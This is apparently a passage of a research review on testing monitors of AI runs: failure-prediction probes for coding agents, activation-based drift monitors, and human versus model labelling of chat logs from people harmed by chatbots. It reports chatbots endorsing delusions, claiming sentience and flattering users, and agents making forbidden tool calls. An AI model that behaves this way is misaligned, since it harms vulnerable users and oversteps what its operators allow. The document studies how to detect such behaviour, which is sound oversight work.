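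Srinivasan and colleagues checked whether better training would help by fine-tuning a small language model on the text of paired successful and failed attempts at the same coding task. At 20,000 tokens into a run, when most agents in that collection had already run tests, the model's within-task AUROC was still 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51). By the end of a run, the overlap between the agent's edits and the correct fix gave a within-task AUROC of 0.62, so successful and failed attempts do eventually diverge. These results support the result of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues but aren't fully independent of it, since the two papers share an author and the SWE-rebench collection.

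### Do the results contradict each other?

None of this refutes *Doomed from the Start*. Coding runs are long, with a median of 52 steps in Silva and colleagues' collection, while over a third of the runs in Ruan and colleagues' data ended within two rounds. The first round makes up much more of a short run, where a bad first move may also be harder to undo.

Ruan and colleagues also used different models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and failures seem to be easier to predict in weaker models. In LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest of the 17 models and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These models differ in more than ability, so this is only an association, but it makes a real within-task signal in Ruan and colleagues' small models quite plausible.

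The rise from 0.591 to 0.896 in WebShop supports the same conclusion. The request was the same in rounds 1 and 3, so the probe had probably picked up information from the run itself. That information could still be about the task, for example if the search results showed that no suitable product existed. All attempts at that task would then look bad by round 3, and the probe would be unable to tell them apart.

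Ruan and colleagues show that a linear probe can predict failure early in short tasks, but not how much of that prediction comes from the individual run rather than the task. Their existing data could settle much of this, because every task has four or eight runs, but they report no within-task AUROC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt the usual interpretation of such results, and fairly strong evidence that early probes add little in long coding runs by capable models.

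### How good a monitor has to be before stopping pays

Recognising difficult tasks is useful in itself. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted the tasks solved. With 2 million tokens, Qwen solved 162 tasks when a policy chose them using the other model's record of success, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. Adding a real monitor that stopped unpromising Laguna runs at turn 5 brought no improvement.

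They then simulated monitors with different levels of within-task AUROC. Stopping runs became worthwhile at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. In the SWE-rebench collection, even a perfect monitor gave no benefit at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens. Stopping a run discards everything the agent has learned about the task, so false alarms waste a lot of work. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise found that letting a run continue beat stopping and restarting it in 216 of 224 settings, with more tasks solved at a lower average cost.

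An operator shouldn't adopt 0.84 as the standard for a drift monitor, because the figure is based on a trade-off between solved tasks and tokens. A drift alarm might call a human reviewer instead of ending the run, and a missed case could harm someone. The comparison with a task-only policy also applies to drift monitors, however. If a monitor mainly recognises risky subjects, an operator could use it to decide which conversations deserve closer review, but would have little reason to interrupt one therapy-like conversation rather than another.

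### The same test for drift

Because scores on the Assistant Axis depend on the subject, a monitor that uses them may separate therapy-like conversations from coding ones. If most of the drift in a test set occurs in the therapy-like conversations, the monitor will have a high AUROC even if it can't tell a drifted therapy-like conversation from a normal one. Most tests of drift monitors can't reveal this because they have only one conversation per opening, so w is zero and the AUROC contains no comparison between two outcomes of the same situation.

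Repeated runs would provide that comparison. An evaluator takes the first ten turns of a conversation and has the model continue it many times with different random sampling, while a script supplies the same user messages each time. People who can't see the monitor's scores then judge which continuations drifted. Suppose that the evaluator does this six times for one therapy-like opening and six times for one coding opening, with higher scores meaning more suspicious:

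| Opening | Scores of drifted runs | Scores of normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like | 7, 10 | 6, 8, 9, 11 |
| Coding | none | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

There are 20 pairs of a drifted run with a normal one. In 12 of them, the drifted run is therapy-like and the normal run is coding. The monitor ranks all 12 correctly because every therapy-like run scores higher than every coding run. In the other eight pairs, both runs are therapy-like, and the monitor ranks four correctly (7 is higher than 6, and 10 is higher than 6, 8 and 9). The pooled AUROC is therefore 16/20, or 0.80, while the AUROC within the therapy-like opening is 4/8, or 0.50. The coding runs don't affect the second figure because none of them drifted.

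Two openings are far too few for a real test. If opening i produces dᵢ drifted and nᵢ normal runs, the within-task AUROC of a useless monitor varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

σ = √(Σ dᵢnᵢ(dᵢ + nᵢ + 1)/12) / Σ dᵢnᵢ

With 30 openings and ten runs of each, if four of every ten runs drifted, σ is 0.036. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a monitor whose true value is 0.5 + 2.8σ, or about 0.60. But only openings with both drifted and undrifted runs count. If a third of openings were mixed in this way, which is typical of the failure data, the evaluator would need about 90 openings and 900 labelled conversations to get 30 usable openings.

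Drift may be even more concentrated in particular situations than failure is. In Cao and colleagues' benchmark, if one of the three models that overstepped most often did so at least once on a task, it overstepped in 83% to 86% of its runs of that task on average. The evaluator may therefore have to run each opening a few times first and keep only those with mixed outcomes.

Since all runs of an opening begin with identical text, every monitor starts at 0.50. How quickly its score rises afterwards shows how much warning it can give. The evaluator should take readings at fixed turns, such as turn 12 or turn 20, rather than a quarter or half of the way through. The length of a run isn't known while it is in progress, and it can reveal the outcome. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one published failure monitor, it scored 0.630 a quarter of the way through each run but only 0.566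 at a fixed turn, with a similar amount of the run available to it.

Cao and colleagues' benchmark would be a better place to try this than a collection of failed runs. It includes several open-weight models, four runs of each task, and a program that identifies each forbidden tool call. The first such call marks the turn when the agent's behaviour changed, but not when its internal state began to drift. Cao and colleagues did not read activations, so an evaluator would have to feed the recorded runs back through the models to get the monitor's scores.

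## Human labels on real chat logs

No program can check whether a chatbot has begun to encourage a delusion, so somebody has to read the conversation. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat histories of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. These logs contain the kind of long, worsening conversation that a drift monitor should catch. But the labels contain many errors, and the logs lack a normal comparison group and the chatbots' activations.

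### 28 kinds of message

The participants came from a support group, a public survey and referrals by journalists. One believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing a kind of message, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing isolation. Because there were 391,562 messages to label, they used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, for most of the labeling. It read each message and the three before it, then rated how well a code fit from 0 to 10. A rating of at least 7 counted as a match, though some codes required at least 9.

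To check the model, the team took 10 messages it had marked with each code and 10 random messages per code, 560 in all. Three team members labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. The model matched the human majority on 77.9% of messages, with a Cohen's κ of 0.566. The humans agreed with each other only slightly more, with a κ of 0.613 on a version for several raters. Both κ values are higher than the 0.42 between ContextEcho's two judges.

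Because half of the sample came from messages the model had marked, the full sample makes it look as if the model rarely misses anything. The random half gives a better idea of its performance across the logs:

| Messages checked | Marked by both | Model only | Humans only | Neither | Model's precision | Model's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 560 | 183 | 116 | 8 | 253 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
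| Random 280 | 19 | 30 | 6 | 225 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

In the random half, the model marked 49 messages and a majority of the human labellers marked 25. On average across the codes, the model probably marks these behaviours about twice as often as people would.

The human majority isn't a perfect standard either. All three raters agreed on only 13 of those 25 messages. Moore and colleagues reviewed a selection of the disagreements and sometimes decided the model's label was right. In one message, the chatbot told a user "I feel your feet on the Earth". Two of the three raters thought this did not misrepresent the chatbot's abilities, but the researchers later decided it probably did.

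### How label errors change a monitor's score

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the labels for one behaviour, endorsing a delusion. They define it as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding fiction, metaphor and jokes. They report that, measured against the human majority, the model's labels had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.82 for chatbot messages, and 0.67 and 0.80 for user messages.

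The chatbot figures come from just 20 messages:

| | Humans: delusion | Humans: no delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model: delusion | 9 | 3 |
| Model: no delusion | 2 | 6 |

Measured against the human majority, the model's labels have a precision of 9/12 and a recall of 9/11. Suppose the human majority is right and a perfect monitor raises an alarm on exactly the 11 messages in the first column. An evaluator who trusts the model's labels will count 12 true cases, of which the monitor caught 9, and report a recall of 0.75. Only 9 of the 11 alarms will match a label, so the evaluator will report a precision of 0.82. In general, a perfect monitor's apparent recall equals the precision of the labels, and its apparent precision equals their recall.

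A monitor that reproduced all of the labelling model's mistakes would get a perfect score, even though a quarter of its alarms would be wrong. This could easily happen if someone trained the monitor on the same kind of labels. The flawed monitor would score higher than one that made no mistakes.

The recall of 0.82 is also probably too high for the logs as a whole. The model marked 28.6% of all chatbot messages as endorsing a delusion and left 71.4% unmarked, but unmarked messages make up only 8 of the 20 in the sample. Humans found delusions in 2 of those 8. If the sampled messages are typical of their groups, the model's recall across the logs is

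(0.286 × 0.75) / (0.286 × 0.75 + 0.714 × 0.25) ≈ 0.55

A perfect monitor's apparent precision would fall to the same figure. But eight messages are far too few to be sure of this, because the 95% interval for 2 out of 8 is consistent with a recall anywhere from about 32% to 90%.

Label errors distort onset labels even more. In the random half of the check, the model wrongly marked 30 of the 255 messages that the human majority had rejected (11.8%). At that rate, if errors were independent, ten normal messages would contain at least one false mark 71% of the time. An evaluator who took the first marked message as the onset would usually place it too early, and a monitor that responded at the right turn would seem late. Requiring several marks close together would help, but it would also move the onset later. It would be better to have people read the turns around the apparent onset.

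Those readers would need more than three messages of context. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A message in the character's voice could look much the same before and after that change, so a reader would need the earlier conversation to tell whether it was still part of a story.

### Do delusional replies sustain themselves?

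Mehta and colleagues used the labels to study how delusional talk persists. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the log-odds of later ones, and the effect fades with every turn. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but its half-life was less than half a chatbot turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages affected its later ones with a half-life of about 2.5 turns. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's earlier messages raised the log-odds of a delusional reply by 1.09 on average, compared with 0.24 for the user's messages.

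The Assistant Axis experiments left open whether a model's condition builds up over a conversation or mostly follows the latest message. This result, which comes from real conversations, favours some build-up. But the evidence is only a pattern over time, and a lasting topic or mood could produce a similar one. The labelling method may also exaggerate the persistence. When the model labelled a chatbot message, the three earlier messages it read normally included one of the chatbot's own, so a delusional reply could make the next one look delusional too. The statistical model treats every label as correct. Mehta and colleagues also note that the labels describe what the chatbot wrote, not its internal state.

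### No normal group

A monitor that raised an alarm in every conversation would do very well on these logs, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They say that their codes describe what happened to the participants and can't classify a log as delusional or not, since several of the behaviours also occur in ordinary chats. For example, the chatbots gave positive affirmation in 65% of their messages, averaged over participants. Without comparison logs, we can't tell whether that is unusual.

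Some of the 4,761 conversations must be fairly normal, since half of them have no more than about 14 messages. A false-alarm rate estimated from the normal ones would apply to people who had delusional conversations at other times, and a chatbot with memory may carry material from those into a conversation that looks ordinary. Messages that expressed romantic interest came in conversations that went on to last more than twice as long, so a monitor could also seem to detect the worst conversations when it was mainly detecting long ones.

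The logs also contain fewer independent cases than the message count suggests. One participant supplied 31% of the messages and two supplied 48%. If the evaluator counts each person once, a monitor that raised an alarm for all 19 participants could still have a true recall of only 85%.

Sharma and colleagues, who started from unselected traffic, found that among Claude conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a reason not to use user ratings as drift labels or to look for drift among the thumbs-down conversations.

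### No activations from the original chatbots

Where the logs identify the chatbot, 81% of the messages involve GPT-4o and 11.8% GPT-5. OpenAI has not released the weights of either model, so outsiders can't compute their activations. OpenAI would need more than the donated text to do so, because the researchers removed hidden system and tool messages that the model may have read. They also kept only one branch where a user had edited a message or regenerated a reply.

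Another model can read the same text, but the activations will be that model's. *DelusionEval* had various models continue short windows of these logs, and their behaviour varied widely. The original replies showed delusional behaviour, such as claims of sentience, in 86.2% of the checks for it. The figure was 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 13% for the small Qwen3.5-9B. A label on the original reply therefore can't show that the new model has drifted.

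Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, reached only 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. They had chosen windows in which the original replies showed bad behavior, so new replies would probably look better even if nothing else had changed. The rerun also lacked the original conversations' system prompts, memories and possibly exact model version.

A better test would record an open-weight model's activations as it continued these histories, and have people label its new replies, ideally several for each history. Long histories would be preferable, because adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the earlier chatbot messages had shown it. The test's main weakness is that another chatbot's messages may put the model in a state it would never reach in its own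 conversations.

### When readers and activation scores disagree

Human readers sometimes disagree with an activation score, and then someone has to decide which is wrong. In the user study by Karny and colleagues, a participant asked a Llama chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator, then gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, +1. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative at every turn, averaging −0.38. The participant had ignored the displayed scores, explaining that they could judge the chatbot from its replies.

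Karny and colleagues count this as a large error by the participant. They measured how well people understood the chatbot by comparing their ratings of six traits with the activation scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1:

error = √(Σ(rating − score)² / 6)

In the first session, participants saw no scores. After chatting for ten minutes, they had an average error of 0.64 with an ordinary assistant and 0.69 with a role-playing one, measured against the chatbot's average scores. Random ratings would have an error of about 0.58 if every score were zero, and about 0.70 if the scores were typically 0.4 away from zero. Participants may therefore have been little closer to the scores than random guesses. Perhaps people are poor judges of a chatbot's internal state, or perhaps the empathy score measures something other than what people mean by empathy. The error also grows when people's ratings are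 more extreme than the scores.

Other cases from the study suggest the topic affects the empathy score. One participant's chatbot scored near zero until the user asked about retirement accounts, when the score fell to −0.65 and stayed low. Another participant asked about politics and savings, and the chatbot's score averaged −0.46. Both participants agreed that the chatbot lacked empathy. But an answer about retirement accounts doesn't call for much empathy, so a low score there doesn't necessarily mean the model has changed character.

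The main evidence that the score is accurate is its close fit to the trait levels requested in system prompts. The people who checked those levels read only the prompts, not the chatbot's replies. The test probably overstates the fit slightly, because half of the test questions came from the set used in building the directions, and the researchers chose the layer that best fitted the test data.

In a second check, the researchers sent the chatbot messages written to push each trait up or down. The average scores all moved in the intended direction, but not always by much. Messages meant to draw out empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66, while those meant to draw out sycophancy raised that score by only 0.06. The small change in sycophancy is discouraging for a drift monitor, since sycophancy is one of the main things it should detect.

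These checks give some reason to trust the activation score, but the user study can't provide any more, because it measures participants' error against that same score. Suppose the score for a trait is s, and careful, independent readers would assign b. A participant who judges perfectly would answer b and have an error of |b − s|, while one who copies the display would answer s and have no error. The display would therefore improve participants' results even if s were meaningless.

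Participants who saw a display had smaller errors, by about a third of a standard deviation. Karny and colleagues argue that these participants couldn't simply have copied the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation rather than a single turn. This is a fair point about how much people understood, but someone who mentally averages the displayed numbers is still agreeing with the display, whether or not it is right.

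The researchers could show a control group scores from a random direction and measure the group's error against those scores. If this group improved as much as the participants who saw the original scores, the improvement would have nothing to do with what the direction represents. To test the score itself, people who had never seen it would need to rate the chatbot's replies turn by turn. As a start, the researchers could use the ratings that all 246 participants gave a chatbot in the first session without a display, and check whether chatbots with higher empathy scores received higher empathy ratings. This would matter more than whether the scores and ratings were equal.

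### Labelling a sample of live traffic

An operator that runs its own model can avoid the worst gaps in the donated logs, because it has the activations and most of its episodes are normal. The remaining difficulty is deciding which episodes people should read.

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 episodes. People label 200 of the flagged episodes and find real drift in 60. They also label 1,000 of the unflagged episodes and find real drift in two.

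| | Episodes | Labelled | Real drift found | Estimated total with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 300 |
| Unflagged | 99,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 198 |

The estimated precision is 60/200, or 30%. The estimated recall is 300/(300 + 198), or about 60%. About 700 of the roughly 99,500 normal episodes had an alarm, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.7%.

People read one in five of the flagged episodes but only one in 99 of the others, so each case found among the flagged episodes stands for five, and each case found among the unflagged ones stands for 99. Pooling the labelled episodes without these weights would suggest that the monitor caught 60 of 62 cases, or 97%, which seriously overstates the share it caught. This correction is called *inverse-probability weighting*, and the estimate of 0.55 for the delusion labels also used it.

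The recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two episodes. The 95% interval for a rate of 2 in 1,000 is about 0.024% to 0.72%, or 24 to 713 missed cases. Even if the figure of 300 were exact, recall could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Uncertainty in the flagged sample matters much less, moving recall only between about 54% and 65%. Extra labels would therefore be more useful on unflagged episodes. If people labelled 5,000 of them and found ten cases, the range would narrow to about 45% to 76%.

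In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test language models that scan agent runs for faults in the benchmark itself, such as broken tools. They aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged runs per benchmark and weighted the results. For broken tools, one scanner's estimated recall was 0.74 (interval 0.42 to 1.00), even though people had checked 167 runs. They calculate that a usable estimate of recall needs about 100 confirmed cases, which they struggled to find. With drift in 498 of 100,000 episodes, the operator would have to read about 20,000 random episodes to find that many.

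### Mistakes by the human labellers

Even rare labelling mistakes can badly distort the estimate of recall. If labellers wrongly report drift in one of every 500 normal episodes, they will find about two "cases" in 1,000 unflagged episodes even when the monitor has missed nothing. In the random half of Moore and colleagues' check, individual raters voted yes 2.9% of the time on messages that the majority rejected. A single labeller with that error rate would add about 29 false cases to the two real ones in the unflagged sample, and the estimated recall would fall from 60% to 9%. Most live traffic should be easier to judge than the delusional logs, but several people should still read every apparent miss, which takes little work because there are so few. They should also reread some of the episodes that the first labeller judged normal, since labellers can overlook drift in a long conversation.

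Labellers should not know which episodes the monitor flagged. In Mohl and colleagues' final test, the reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The operator can avoid this by mixing flagged and unflagged episodes in random order and hiding the scores.

### Using another signal to find missed cases

Random sampling wastes most of the labellers' time when cases are rare. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that the ideal sample would concentrate on the defective cases, but finding those requires the labels one is trying to collect. An automatic score can guide the sampling instead. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) divides items into groups by such a score and has people label a fixed number from each. The simplest version of its estimate uses only the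 human labels, weighted by the size of each group, so a bad automatic score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Forming the groups by the monitor's own score can help find missed cases, since many may lie just below the threshold, but it can't help with drift that the monitor doesn't register at all. A language model that reads the text would be a useful second signal. Suppose it picks out 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged episodes. People label 400 of these and find 30 real cases, which implies 150 among the 2,000. They also label 1,000 of the other 97,000 and find none. The estimated recall is then 300/450, or 67%. However, finding none in 1,000 is still compatible with a rate of 0.37%, or about 357 more missed cases, so recall could be as low as 37%. The operator therefore still needs a large random sample of the episodes that neither method picked out.

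The operator must also record how each episode entered the sample. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-term conversations with AI, keeps two samples separate. A proportional sample of 1,169 usable messages contained only 40 that required memory of earlier conversations, so the researchers searched the remaining messages and added 364 that did. They use the added messages to compare systems, but never to estimate how common such messages are. An operator could likewise collect drifted episodes from user complaints and use them to compare two monitors. Those episodes could not be used to estimate precision or the false-alarm rate, and recall measured on them would apply only to the kind of drift that users complain about.

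Privacy limits human labelling of real chat logs. Sharma and colleagues analysed their 1.5 million conversations with an automated tool that produces summaries, and did not view users' data without permission. If labellers can see only the conversations of users who consent, the estimates will describe those users, who may be less likely than others to have the conversations that matter most.

Labellers will also count a correct alarm as false if the model's internal state has changed but its replies remain normal. An operator worried about that kind of drift could follow some conversations with apparently false alarms for longer, to see whether they go wrong more often than similar conversations without an alarm.
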